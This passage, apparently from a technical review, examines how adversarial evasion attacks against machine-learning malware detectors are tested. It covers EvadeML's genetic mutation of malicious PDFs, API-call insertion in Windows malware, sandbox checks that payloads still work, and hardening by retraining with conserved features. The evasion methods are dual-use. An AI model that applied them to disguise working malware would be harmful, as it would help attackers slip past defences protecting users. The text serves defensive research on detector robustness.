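EvadeML takes this second approach. It assumes an attacker who can submit files to the classifier and see their scores but doesn't know how the classifier works internally. It searches using genetic programming, which randomly changes a group of candidate files, keeps the more promising ones and repeats.

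The software reads the malicious PDF as a tree of objects and makes 48 variants of it. Each object has a 10% chance of mutation. A mutation deletes the object, inserts another after it, or replaces it (Tong and colleagues call this a swap). The new objects come from three benign PDFs that the classifier scores as especially harmless. The classifier then scores each variant, and a sandbox called Cuckoo opens it in an old version of Adobe's Acrobat Reader and records network activity.

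A fitness function combines the two results. PDFrate's score runs from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, so for this detector the function is

fitness(x) = 0.5 − PDFrate(x) if the sandbox observes the original malicious behavior,

and the lowest possible value otherwise. A positive fitness means that the variant evades the detector and has passed the sandbox test. Without the sandbox, the search could lower the score simply by deleting the payload. Further random edits are very unlikely to restore a lost payload, so the software replaces broken variants with the original file or with one of the best variants found so far. The search stops when it finds an evasion or after 20 generations. It also saves sequences of edits that worked and tries them on other seeds.

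Xu and colleagues reported evasions for all 500 seeds against both PDFrate and SL2013, although a bug affected the SL2013 result. Some evasions needed only small changes, such as inserting a few benign pages, which lowered one file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. The researchers note that a failed search would not have shown the detectors to be robust, because a skilled attacker can make changes that a random search would miss.

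*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reuses the 500 seeds for an attack that does not need the classifier's score. It separates the detector from a "tester", which reports only whether a variant is still malicious. The attack counts how many random edits it takes to change the detector's decision and how many to change the tester's, and uses these counts to guide the search.

### From 10,980 files to 500 seeds

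A sandbox can confirm that a variant still works only if the original file works there too. Xu and colleagues therefore filtered malware from Contagio, a public archive, before the experiment.

| Requirement | Files remaining |
|---|---|
| Malicious PDF in the archive | 10,980 |
| Wepawet finds network calls in the payload | 9,688 |
| The sandbox observes network activity | 1,414 |
| The file is unique and still works after the PDF software rewrites it | 1,384 |
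| Both detectors flag the file | 500 |

The sandbox requirement removed 8,274 files, about 85% of those that reached it. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect network simulation and to malware that may detect sandboxes. If they had kept these files as seeds, variants of them would probably have failed the sandbox check too, even if they evaded the detectors. The detectors would then have appeared to withstand the attack on about 85% or more of the seeds.

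The last requirement removes files that already evade a detector. PDFrate flagged 1,378 of the 1,384 files, but SL2013 flagged only 502. Evasion robustness therefore covers only malware that a detector initially catches, so a detector could score high on it while missing a lot of ordinary malware.

The researchers also needed a sign of malicious behavior that stayed the same from one run to the next. They ran each seed ten times and compared six ways of summarizing its network activity. The best summary combined the web addresses the malware requested with the host names it looked up. It detected activity in all 500 seeds and matched the seed's most common result in 95% of runs on average, but in only half the runs for the least consistent seed. Even with this measure, a comparison based on a single run would reject an unmodified file about one time in twenty. A less reliable summary, based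 on destination addresses in the network traffic, worked for 476 seeds and matched in 85% of runs on average, but in only one of ten for the least consistent seed.

Xu and colleagues argue that keeping less than 5% of the archive does no harm as long as the selection isn't biased, since most of the samples were lost because of the test environment. A real attacker knows what the payload should do and can build a suitable test for it. This is a fair defense of the conclusion that the detectors are vulnerable, but the seeds are a narrow sample. All 500 access the network and exploit one of two flaws in Acrobat Reader, with 333 exploiting one and 167 the other. Tong and colleagues took their seeds from the same set, so their results share this limitation.

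### How a faulty check changes the result

A check that is too lax accepts broken files as evasions and makes the classifier look less robust than it is, while one that is too strict rejects working files and makes it look more robust. Lax checks are more harmful because an automated search tries many variants and needs only one success per seed.

Suppose that a search produces 300 variants of one seed that evade the classifier but no longer work, and that the check wrongly accepts 1% of such files. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

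1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The seed then almost certainly counts as an evasion, even though the check is right 99 times out of 100. Suppose instead that the search finds five working evasions and the check wrongly rejects half of all working files at random. The chance that it rejects all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the seed still usually counts correctly.

A strict check distorts results more when its errors are systematic. For example, malware that never runs in a virtual machine will fail the check however many variants the search tries, and evaluators will wrongly count those failures as robustness in the classifier. Filtering such malware out of the seeds largely prevents this problem but does not help when the check is too lax. In that case, the successful variants need a second test, preferably with a different tool.

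False evasions can also affect adversarial retraining by teaching the classifier to flag files that have lost their payload, some of which may closely resemble ordinary documents.

Published attack files can fail a later check. Tong and colleagues ran 500 published PDFs from the reverse mimicry attack, which hides a malicious script in a benign document. The Cuckoo sandbox observed malicious behavior in only 376. The other 124 may have been broken from the start or needed a different PDF reader. Leaving them out was safer, because otherwise a detector that passed a harmless file would have counted as evaded.

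Errors in measuring the classifier's response matter as much as errors in testing the file. Tong and colleagues found a bug in EvadeML's feature extraction that had caused the original experiments to evaluate SL2013 on the wrong feature vectors. With the corrected code, they measured 16% evasion robustness for this detector, rather than the 0% that Xu and colleagues had reported, so it was still highly vulnerable. A careful sandbox test could not have revealed the error, because the sandbox does not check the feature vector.

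### Verifying function in recent studies

Recent attacks on Windows malware detectors are designed to preserve the program's behavior and then tested to check that they do. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacks detectors that run a program and examine its API calls, which are its requests to the operating system. The attack adds calls that should have no effect on the program's work, gives them valid arguments, and restores the program's state afterwards. The researchers note that formally proving equivalence is impossible because it would require solving the halting problem, so they also run the original and modified programs five times each.

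If O₁ to O₅ are the sets of calls and arguments recorded from the original, and M₁ to M₅ those from the modified program, the function counts as preserved when

O₁ ∩ … ∩ O₅ ⊆ M₁ ∪ … ∪ M₅.

To pass the test, a modified program must make, in at least one of its runs, every call that appears in all the original runs. This held in 89% of cases. Digregorio and colleagues call the figure a lower bound, because a program that behaves differently from run to run can fail by chance. But the test can also be too lenient. It ignores the order and frequency of calls, and it leaves out any malicious action missing from even one of the original runs. The true share could therefore be above or below 89%.

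The researchers also re-ran the modified programs to see whether they still evaded the detector, and the results varied far more than in feature space. When the attack edited recorded call sequences from one malware collection, it succeeded 98.6% of the time while adding up to 70% more calls. When it modified programs from the same collection and ran them again, allowing up to 120% more calls, only 57% or 65% of runs evaded the detector, depending on the search strategy. A new run may differ from the one used to plan the changes, and some programs don't give the attacker access to the calls the attack needs. The study's highest success rate for real programs, 99%, comes from 72 of 73 runs in one favorable subset.

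*PhantomCall* (2026) tests an attack that inserts small functions into Windows malware. It measures how much a program's behavior changes by comparing sequences of API calls:

d(x, y) = Lev(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|).

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The normalized distance is 0 for identical sequences and at most 1. The researchers ran each original program twice and its modified version once. A modified program passed if its distance from the first original run was below the 99.5th percentile of the distances between the two original runs.

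This allows for natural variation, but the threshold is the same for every program in a test group and depends on the least consistent ones. A program that normally behaves very consistently could therefore change substantially and still pass. The researchers also excluded programs that made fewer than 20 calls in either original run, because a few differences would have affected the distance too much. As a result, the results provide little evidence about malware that is mostly inactive in a sandbox.

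Of 1,706 evasive programs, 1,559 (91%) passed the test. The pass rate ranged from 86 to 97% depending on the detector and its false positive limit. Of the 147 that failed, 64 behaved too differently from the original and 83 made fewer than 20 calls. The attack's reported success rates of 85 to 100% include evasive programs that failed this test, so the share of malware that both evaded detection and kept its function was probably somewhat lower.

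The inserted functions should preserve a program's behavior because they leave its memory and registers unchanged as it runs, but this argument from construction does not cover changes to the program's file. Many of the programs that failed store extra data at the end of their own file, and the attack moves this data by inserting a new section ahead of it. *PhantomCall* suggests that the programs looked for the data at its old position and read the wrong bytes. In the tests on two of the three detectors, 52 of the 54 programs with altered behavior had such data.

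Without a behavioral test, problems of this kind can go unnoticed in large collections. In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček released 44,347 modified Windows programs labeled by malware family and 33,596 labeled by type in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They used five existing attack tools and removed files without a valid program format, but they did not test whether the programs still worked, which they considered beyond the scope of their work. The tools are designed to preserve function, but the researchers acknowledge that the tools sometimes produce faulty programs, and no figure exists for the share of released programs that work.

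Their other checks did find faulty output. One tool, Pesidious, returned the same file for different input programs 332 times in the family collection and 2,143 times in the type collection. It also returned 59 and 443 programs unchanged, respectively. Košťál and Jureček replaced these files, but comparing inputs and outputs can't detect a new, valid file that no longer works. In the family collection, 98.35% of the programs that the EMBER classifier had flagged evaded it after modification. Those programs parse, but an unknown number of them may no longer be malware.

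## Testing the simplified model on PDF malware detectors

Tong and colleagues tested on four PDF detectors whether hardening against a feature-space attack also stops real attacks, using EvadeML as the real attack. They first reported the experiment in a 2017 draft, *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, and the final version followed in 2019 with slightly different figures.

### The protocol

The feature-space attack served as the proxy and EvadeML as the target. For each detector, the researchers took five steps:

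1. They trained the detector in the ordinary way and measured its evasion robustness against EvadeML.
2. They hardened one copy by adversarial retraining with the feature-space attack.
3. They hardened another copy in the same way with EvadeML.
4. They attacked both copies with EvadeML, starting from malicious files that had played no part in the retraining.
5. They compared the two results, and also compared how well each version classified unmodified files.

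The copy hardened with EvadeML is a comparison for the proxy-hardened copy. If the proxy-hardened copy still misses many attacks, the cause may be the proxy, or it may be that the detector's features are too easy to manipulate. If the EvadeML-hardened copy does much better with the same features and learning algorithm, the features are not the cause.

The EvadeML-hardened copy has an advantage because it trained on the attack used in the test. Tong and colleagues also took the objects that EvadeML inserts from the same harmless PDFs for both training and testing, so this copy may partly have learned to recognize those objects. Defenses that fit one attack were already a concern. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, a 2014 paper by Šrndić and Laskov, reports that a defense proposed for PDFrate worked only when the attack exactly matched the one its designers had anticipated.

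Retraining with EvadeML is also slow. It took about six days on two servers for SL2013, so a proxy would be useful if it worked.

### How the proxy attack searches

The proxy looks for the feature vector x that solves

minimize f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x),

where λ sets the price of moving away from the original malware's vector, x_M. If every feature is 0 or 1, the squared distance c is just the number of features that differ from the original. The main comparisons use λ = 0.005, so each changed feature adds 0.005 to the total.

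Tong and colleagues solve this with a method called coordinate greedy. The search picks a feature at random, changes it, and keeps the change if the total goes down. It repeats this until no single change lowers the total. Each changed feature adds 0.005 to the total, so a change that lowers the score by 0.02 lowers the total by 0.015, and the search keeps it. A change that lowers the score by only 0.003 raises the total by 0.002, and the search rejects it. Returning a feature to its original value removes its 0.005, so the search also undoes an earlier change if doing so raises the score by less than 0.005.

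This kind of search can get stuck, for example when two changes would lower the score a lot together but each would raise it slightly alone, because the search would never make the first change. Tong and colleagues therefore repeat it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They cite earlier work suggesting that this comes close to the true minimum.

The attack has no fixed limit on the number of changes. It continues after the detector classifies the vector as benign, making the vector look as harmless as possible, which Tong and colleagues consider typical of real attacks too. But the formula doesn't ensure that the payload still works, since removing the entry that launches a malicious script carries the same 0.005 penalty as adding a line of metadata.

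In the draft, Tong and colleagues also tried to make the attacker's penalties for changing features more realistic for SL2013. The penalty was 0.5 for features that were relatively more common in malicious files, on the theory that these are more likely to matter to the payload, and 0.05 for all others. A detector hardened against this attacker withstood EvadeML on only 10% of the test seeds, compared with 16% for the original detector. However, the penalties were 10 to 100 times as large as at λ = 0.005, which made the attacker much weaker overall. The poor result may come from the size of the penalties and not from making them unequal.

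### Four detectors and one archive

Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, analyze a PDF's structure. SL2013 has 6,087 features, and the tested version of Hidost has 961.

The other two are versions of PDFrate, which classifies PDFs by their content and metadata. Its developers documented only 135 of its 202 features, so Tong and colleagues used Mimicus, a research copy that Šrndić and Laskov built from those 135. The real-valued version rescales each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, while the binary version uses a threshold to convert each of the same features to 0 or 1.

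All four detectors use the same learning algorithm, a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel. It scores a new file by comparing it with certain files from the training data. Each of these pushes the score toward its own label, with a strength proportional to

exp(−γ·d²),

where d is the distance between the two vectors. For SL2013, γ is 0.0025 and d² is the number of paths on which the files differ. A training file that differs from the new one in 277 paths still has half the influence of an identical one. A single vector added during retraining can therefore affect the score of many files that don't closely resemble it.

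The files came from the Contagio archive. The training set had 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs, and a separate test set had 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign ones. Of the 500 seeds that Xu and colleagues had selected for EvadeML, 400 belonged to the training data and 100 to the test data. Tong and colleagues randomly chose 40 of the 400 for retraining and used all 100 test seeds to measure evasion robustness. Using only 40 saved time, and they thought it realistic because most malware in circulation isn't tailored to a particular detector. Retraining with EvadeML added up to 40 new vectors per round, so ten rounds added at most 400 to a training set of about 10,000 files.

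### Results against EvadeML

The table gives the share of the 100 test seeds for which EvadeML failed. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Original | Hardened with the feature-space attack | Hardened with EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% (10–24) | 62% (52–71) | 96% (90–98) |
| Hidost | 2% (1–7) | 70% (60–78) | 98% (93–99) |
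| Real-valued PDFrate | 2% (1–7) | 100% (96–100) | 96% (90–98) |
| Binary PDFrate | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) | No retraining needed |

For the two structural detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, the simplified model was much better than nothing but fell well short of EvadeML. For real-valued PDFrate, it did at least as well as EvadeML. The results for binary PDFrate don't show whether the simplified model works, because EvadeML never evaded the original detector. Hidost was initially easier to evade than SL2013, although its developers had redesigned it partly to resist evasion.

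The draft has 60% instead of 62% for the proxy-hardened SL2013 and 99% instead of 98% for the EvadeML-hardened Hidost. Neither difference affects the comparison.

One way to summarize the results is to ask how much of the possible gain the proxy delivers. The recovered share is the robustness gained by hardening against the proxy, divided by the gain from hardening against the target:

recovered share = (P − O) / (T − O),

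where O is the evasion robustness of the original detector, P that of the proxy-hardened copy and T that of the target-hardened copy. A share of 0 means that the proxy achieved nothing, and 1 means that it did as well as the target.

| Detector | Calculation | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | (62 − 16) / (96 − 16) | 0.58 |
| Hidost | (70 − 2) / (98 − 2) | 0.71 |
| Real-valued PDFrate | (100 − 2) / (96 − 2) | 1.04 |
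| Binary PDFrate | 0 / 0 | Undefined |

The result depends on a correct baseline. A feature-extraction bug in EvadeML had produced a baseline of 0% for the original SL2013. With that figure, the recovered share would have been 62/96, or 0.65, and the proxy would have looked better than it was.

The share can also make the remaining risk look small. Hidost recovered 71% of the possible gain, but EvadeML still got 30 of 100 seeds past the proxy-hardened copy, 15 times as many as the 2 it got past the copy hardened with EvadeML.

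### What hardening cost on ordinary files

Evasion robustness should be read alongside the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every file would have 100% evasion robustness but be useless. All three detectors that needed hardening had worse false positive rates when hardened against the feature-space attack than when hardened against EvadeML.

Retraining with EvadeML barely reduced performance by this measure. The AUC stayed above 99.9% in all three cases, and at false positive rates close to zero, the hardened Hidost caught more malware than the original.

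After retraining with the feature-space attack, SL2013 kept an AUC above 99% but lost a little detection at low false positive rates. Hidost's AUC stayed above 99.9%, but its detection dropped significantly at false positive rates below 1%. Real-valued PDFrate, the one detector for which the proxy had matched EvadeML, lost the most. Its AUC fell slightly below 99%, and its loss in detection was especially large at false positive rates below 15%, a range that includes every setting a mail provider could tolerate. Binary PDFrate also became less accurate on ordinary files, although it had nothing to gain from retraining.

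Some of the 100% robustness of real-valued PDFrate could come from a greater tendency to call files malicious. Tong and colleagues measured evasion at each model's own threshold, where the hardened copies may have had different false positive rates. A fairer comparison would first adjust every copy to the same false positive rate, say 0.1%, and then attack it.

Retraining on real evasive files can raise the false positive rate more than it did for Tong and colleagues. Evans (2017), one of EvadeML's developers, described in the lecture *Adversarial Machine Learning* how his group retrained Hidost on evasive variants. On benign files from Contagio, the false positive rate rose from zero to 30% after the first retraining and 53% after the second. On a set labeled "genome", it reached 78% and then 85%. The EvadeML paper uses that word for the harmless PDFs that supply the inserted objects. If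 the lecture slides use it the same way, the retrained detector had learned to treat those objects as signs of malware.

The slides don't describe the retraining in enough detail to explain why the two groups got such different results. They may have added different numbers of variants or used different learning algorithms. Evans lists the newer Hidost as a random forest, while Tong and colleagues used a support vector machine. We can't assume that retraining with EvadeML generally has as small a downside as Tong and colleagues found.

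### How much 100 seeds can show

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For an observed share p among n seeds, the formula is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It suits small samples and extreme results. The simpler textbook formula gives a range of zero width when a detector withstands all 100 attacks, as if that proved it would withstand every attack. The Wilson interval for 100 out of 100 goes down to 96%.

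For SL2013, the 95% confidence interval is 52 to 71% for the result of 62 out of 100 seeds, and 90 to 98% for the result of 96 out of 100. The intervals are far apart, so the proxy's shortfall is very unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. The same is true of Hidost.

On real-valued PDFrate, by contrast, the proxy-hardened copy withstood all 100 attacks, and the EvadeML-hardened copy withstood 96 of 100. If the two copies were equally robust, all four failures would fall on the same copy about 12% of the time. The recovered share of 1.04 is therefore good evidence that hardening with the proxy worked about as well as hardening with EvadeML on this detector, but weak evidence that it worked better.

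The data also do not show that the proxy worked better for Hidost than for SL2013. Treating the three figures behind each share as independent gives an approximate 95% range of 0.45 to 0.70 for SL2013 and 0.61 to 0.80 for Hidost. These ranges overlap, though both are well below 1.

These calculations assume that each seed is independent, which is too optimistic. Because EvadeML reuses successful edits, one discovery can produce many evasions. In the original attack on PDFrate, Xu and colleagues found that a single page insertion was enough to evade detection for 155 of the 500 seeds. If the 100 test seeds carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval for 62% would widen to 43–78%, which still would not include the EvadeML-hardened result.

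Statistics also can't correct for the narrow choice of seeds, because the intervals only describe what might happen with more seeds of this kind, not with malware that works differently. The choice of the 40 retraining seeds and the random steps within EvadeML add further variation that only repeated runs of the whole experiment could measure.

### What a failed search leaves open

Evasion robustness is the number of seeds for which EvadeML found no evasive variant within a limited budget. Each search tries up to about 960 files, with 48 variants in each of at most 20 generations. Far more files are possible. In Chen and colleagues' data, insertions under the /Pages part of a PDF alone could produce up to 2^1,195 different feature vectors.

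Suppose every seed can be modified to evade the detector, but a single run of the search has only a 30% chance of finding a way to do it. One run per seed would give an evasion robustness of about 70%. Five runs per seed would give 0.7⁵, or about 17%, for the same detector. A failed run is therefore only evidence that an evasion is hard to find with this search.

Something similar happened in the original EvadeML experiments. Xu and colleagues repeated the failed searches, reusing successful edits from earlier rounds. They needed four rounds to evade PDFrate with all 500 seeds, and two for SL2013. Had they stopped after the first round, they would have reported some robustness for both.

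Chen and colleagues later improved EvadeML's search and ran it for between three days and two weeks per model. They targeted neural networks with Hidost-style features, including one they had hardened by adversarial training in feature space. The search eventually evaded the hardened network with every seed. Hardening did make evasion harder in most cases. Evading the hardened network with every seed took up to 252 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary one. But the easiest evasion took fewer changes on the hardened network (39) than on the ordinary one (49).

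These networks differ from the models that Tong and colleagues tested, so the result doesn't show that a longer search would bring SL2013's 62% down to zero. But it does make it unwise to read 62% as the share of malware that is safe from evasion. The comparison between two copies is more dependable, because both faced the same search with the same budget. However, a copy trained on EvadeML may resist EvadeML's attacks better than it would resist another attacker's.

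### Why the detectors responded differently

Tong and colleagues conclude that feature-space hardening works on detectors that use content but has limited effect on those that use structure. Their results fit that conclusion, but only one content-based detector, the original PDFrate, was vulnerable enough to test it. Unlike the structure-based SL2013 and Hidost, PDFrate also has real-valued features, and it has far fewer features than they do. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A version of PDFrate with binary features could have separated the effect of using content from that of using real-valued features, but EvadeML failed completely against it.

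One plausible explanation is that EvadeML's evasions of PDFrate tend to move its features in the same few directions, toward larger files with more fonts, objects and other content. A feature-space attack that tries to make a file look benign could easily move them the same way, and training against it would then block the real attack as well. Xu and colleagues point out that deleting an object from a PDF directly removes its structural path and those of its descendants, while the same edit affects PDFrate's features less predictably. In one of their examples, inserting some harmless pages raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70, the number of objects from 11 to 230 and the file size from about 36,000 to 504,000 bytes, and changed several features that record where objects sit in the file. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the feature vectors that the two attacks produce for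 these detectors, though Dyrmishi and colleagues did find such an overlap in direction in the botnet case where unrealistic hardening worked.

For structural detectors, the proxy may often produce feature vectors for files that no longer work. Paths that belong to the payload are strong signs of malware, so removing them lowers the score effectively, and the formula penalizes this no more than any other change. Retraining then makes the detector flag vectors without a payload, but some evasions that keep the payload still work.

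Experiments by Chen and colleagues support the first half of this explanation. They ran an unrestricted gradient attack on neural networks that used structural features, then converted the resulting vectors into real PDFs. The models classified only 0.62% of the vectors correctly on average, but their average robustness against the real PDFs was 94.25%, largely because the attack often broke the files. A second attack, on detectors built from decision trees, succeeded with every malicious test file in feature space, but none of the PDFs made from its vectors was still malicious because the attack had deleted the exploit. The conversion method was simple, and a more careful one might have preserved the malicious behavior of some files.

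The second half of the idea is that these broken examples limit the hardening. Tong and colleagues tested this by preventing the proxy from changing conserved features, which the malicious function depends on, and robustness improved.

The robustness of binary PDFrate surprised the researchers, and they don't fully explain it. A likely reason is that EvadeML mostly increases feature values. All 16,985 evasive variants that Xu and colleagues found for PDFrate were larger files than their seeds, and nearly all had more objects and streams. Once a count is above the threshold, its binary feature is 1 and further increases have no effect. This would remove most of the gradual changes that a random search can build on, although a count that goes from 0 to 70 may still cross the threshold.

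### Later checks and newer detectors

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* later tested the Hidost model that Tong and colleagues had hardened with conserved features and released. On Contagio, its AUC was 0.9984, close to the 0.9982 reported in the original paper. But at the model's own threshold, it flagged 4.96% of the benign files. On a more recent and varied collection, it flagged 12.59% of the benign files, while the share of malware it caught fell only from 99.75% to 97.31%.

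The researchers attribute the rise to harmless PDFs having changed more over time than malicious ones. They also argue that hardening can't make up for weak features. Their retest used the finished model without repeating the retraining, so it confirms the model's performance on ordinary files but adds no new evidence to the comparison between proxy and target.

Newer data would allow a better version of that comparison. *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (2026) uses 24,337 PDFs, with malicious files gathered between 2017 and 2025. It describes each file by 42 numerical features, such as file size, number of pages and the presence of structural keywords. *PDFInspect* (2026) extracts more than 170 features from over 100,000 files, combining text, structure, statistics and the graph of references between objects. A detector that combines features this way would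 be a useful test case because it doesn't fit the division between structure-based and content-based detectors.

The evidence that some new detectors are robust still comes from simulated changes to features. A master's thesis by Battineni Anvitha, *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), presents a detector with 97 features that reached 98.55% accuracy on Contagio files. In a feature-level simulation of nine kinds of structural edits, none evaded it. The thesis has a stronger argument for one of the nine, repacking compressed data, which changes the bytes stored in a PDF but not the decompressed data, so features computed from the decompressed data can't change. For the other edits, the result depends on how accurately the simulation models their effects on the features. The thesis also implements all nine as operations on real PDFs, so the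 same detector could be tested on files that a sandbox has confirmed still work.

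## Adding domain constraints to the simplified model

The feature-space attack in the PDF experiment could remove features that the payload needs. Tong and colleagues keep the attack but stop it from changing a few "conserved" features. A feature is conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function.

If S is the set of conserved features, the attacker now has to solve

minimize f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x), subject to x_i = x_M,i for every i in S.

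Each conserved feature must keep its value from the original malware. The search method, the penalty and the retraining procedure stay the same, so the attack is still fast and needs no real files.

In the six-feature example, S would contain a and b, so the attacker's best move is to add all four harmless objects. This attack succeeds against Model 1 but fails against Model 3, which the two-change test had wrongly rejected.

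### Finding the conserved features

Tong and colleagues identify conserved features automatically, in three steps.

1. **Deletion.** The software deletes one object from a malicious PDF, saves the rest as a new file and opens it in the Cuckoo sandbox. If the malicious behavior persists, the object's structural path is not conserved. Otherwise the path becomes a candidate. The software repeats this for every object. If several objects share a path, it deletes them together, so that the feature really changes from 1 to 0.
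2. **Replacement.** The software replaces the object at each candidate path with one from a benign PDF and runs the file again. If the malicious behavior persists, the path is no longer a candidate.
3. **Merging.** The first two steps give a separate list for each file, but the attack needs one list for all malware. An algorithm called forward elimination pools the lists and then drops any path that was non-conserved in at least β times as many files as it was conserved in.

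Tong and colleagues set β = 3, which keeps a path on the list if more than a quarter of the files that contain it need it. For example, a path that ten files need is removed only if at least 30 others can do without it. Tong and colleagues chose a value above 1 because they preferred to protect a feature that only some malware needs.

Paths also depend on one another. Deleting the object at /OpenAction removes /OpenAction/JS too, because the second path runs through the first. The software records these dependencies. When forward elimination drops a path, it also drops the paths that depend on it, because a file that still works without the parent also works without its children.

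For Hidost, the researchers translated the SL2013 list using Hidost's rules for merging paths. Binary PDFrate has no structural paths, so they deleted each file's conserved paths one at a time, noted which PDFrate features changed from 1 to 0, and merged those lists the same way.

| Detector | All features | Conserved features |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8: /Names, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS, /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S, /Pages |
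| Hidost | 961 | 7: the same paths without /OpenAction/S |
| Binary PDFrate | 135 | 4: count_javascript, count_js, count_page, count_box_other |

Some of these are obvious, such as /OpenAction/JS, the path to the script. /Pages contains nothing malicious, but removing it can stop an embedded script from working.

### Why statistical selection misses them

Developers often reduce a feature set with l_1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights in a linear model and so pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. When Tong and colleagues tuned this method to keep as many features as there were conserved features, it recovered only 3 of the 8 conserved features for SL2013, 3 of the 7 for Hidost and 1 of the 4 for binary PDFrate. Recovering all of them required keeping 510, 154 and 83 features respectively. EvadeML also easily evaded the SL2013 model with eight statistically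 chosen features.

Statistical selection picks features that separate malicious files from benign ones in the training data, but a conserved feature may be common in both. Practically every PDF has pages, for example, so /Pages is little help in telling whether a file is malicious. Some of the best statistical signals come from what Tong and colleagues call attacker "laziness". Malware authors often leave out the document's author metadata, but they could easily add it.

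Feature selection can take attackers into account. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) rates sets of PDF keyword counts by accuracy and by how many keywords an attacker must add to each malicious file to evade detection. But adding keywords to a PDF is easy, so having to add more of them may not mean much more work for the attacker. The method also doesn't test which features the payload needs.

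EvadeML never evaded a version of SL2013 that used only conserved features, but that version made too many mistakes on ordinary files. At a false positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of malicious files. A detector that checked only for JavaScript missed 14% at the same rate, because some harmless documents contain scripts and some malicious ones use other means. Detectors that rely only on conserved features also fail against attacks designed to get around those features. Tong and colleagues therefore put the conserved features into the attack model and kept the detector's full feature set.

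### Robustness after constrained hardening

The next table shows evasion robustness against EvadeML on the same 100 test seeds as before. Tong and colleagues tried holding the full list of features fixed, and also only those that involve JavaScript, to represent the choice an expert would naturally make. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | No constraint | JavaScript features fixed | All conserved features fixed | Hardened with EvadeML |
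|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 62% (52–71) | 100% (96–100) | 87% (79–92) | 96% (90–98) |
| Hidost | 70% (60–78) | 53% (43–62) | 100% (96–100) | 98% (93–99) |
| Binary PDFrate | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) | No retraining needed |

With the full list, the recovered share rose from 0.58 to 0.89 for SL2013 and from 0.71 to 1.02 for Hidost. Fixing eight of 6,087 features closed most of the gap for SL2013, and fixing seven closed all of it for Hidost.

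The constraint also reduced the damage to performance on ordinary files. SL2013's AUC stayed above 99.9%, though it detected slightly less malware at extremely low false positive rates. Binary PDFrate's robustness could not improve, but it detected clearly more malware at low false positive rates than the copy hardened without the constraint. This fits the idea that hardening against the unconstrained attack had trained detectors to flag vectors without a payload. Hidost's AUC was about 99.8%, but it still detected less malware than the EvadeML-hardened copy at very low false positive rates.

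The JavaScript results are harder to explain. Fixing the same four paths worked better than fixing the full list in SL2013, but worse than using no constraint at all in Hidost. A correct but incomplete list can therefore make a proxy worse. Tong and colleagues call their evidence on small variations in the list mixed and leave the question open. They give one figure per model, so chance might explain part of the difference. Until someone checks this by retraining the models repeatedly, a developer who writes such a list by hand has to test the hardened detector against a real attack.

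### Objections and replies

The definition covers only binary features, such as whether a path is present. Requiring an exact value makes less sense for a real-valued feature such as file size, because a payload does not need the file to be exactly 36,000 bytes. Tong and colleagues leave real-valued features to future work and suggest that meaningful conserved features may be harder to find there. A partial solution is to fix a range instead of a value. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, describes a "box" constraint that sets lower and upper limits on each feature to represent feasible changes to a file. A conserved feature is then the special case in which both limits equal the original value, and a count that must not fall to zero has a lower limit of 1.

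A second problem is that malware can need a feature in one file and not in another. A script may start from /OpenAction in one PDF and from /Names/JavaScript in another. Because β = 3, a path can stay on the list even if nearly three quarters of the files that contain it work without it. The constraint then forbids changes that a real attacker could make to those files. The definition also covers changes to each feature only on its own, so an attacker might still change several conserved features together, for instance by moving a script from one place to another. The constraint therefore removes many useless vectors from B but may also remove some that belong to R, so constrained robustness can't prove that real attacks will fail. Using each file's own list would reduce the error caused by differences between files, but it would require sandbox tests on every malicious file that the attack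 modifies.

The list also depends on the malware the researchers sampled. The 500 seeds exploit only two flaws in Acrobat Reader, and half of the eight SL2013 features involve JavaScript, which 14% of the malicious test files do not use. Malware that exploits a font or an image might need other paths. The procedure is automatic, so developers can repeat it on new samples if the malware runs in their sandbox.

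Random sandbox errors should be a minor problem. If the sandbox missed the behavior of a working file once in twenty runs, an unimportant path would fail both the deletion and the replacement test in about one file in 400, assuming independent errors. Forward elimination would then almost always discard it. Systematic errors would remain, such as keeping a path that only the sandbox's old version of Acrobat Reader requires.

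Testing paths one at a time can also miss conserved features. If a file launches its payload in two ways, deleting either launcher leaves the other working, so neither looks conserved even though the attacker must keep one. The replacement step also seems stricter than the definition. If a file needs an object at some path but works with any harmless one, the step drops that path from the list, even though an attacker can't delete it.

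The main reply to all these objections is that the full list improved every result on these detectors that had room for improvement. The list doesn't have to be exact to do this if it stops the proxy from wasting effort on the wrong changes.

### Constraints written by hand

Conserved features are one kind of domain constraint. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes mutability constraints (which features can change), structural constraints (which types, ranges and encodings are valid) and relationships between features. Of the 53 studies reviewed, 33 considered mutability, but only 13 considered all three. According to the review, incomplete or badly specified constraints can allow invalid examples or restrict the attack too much.

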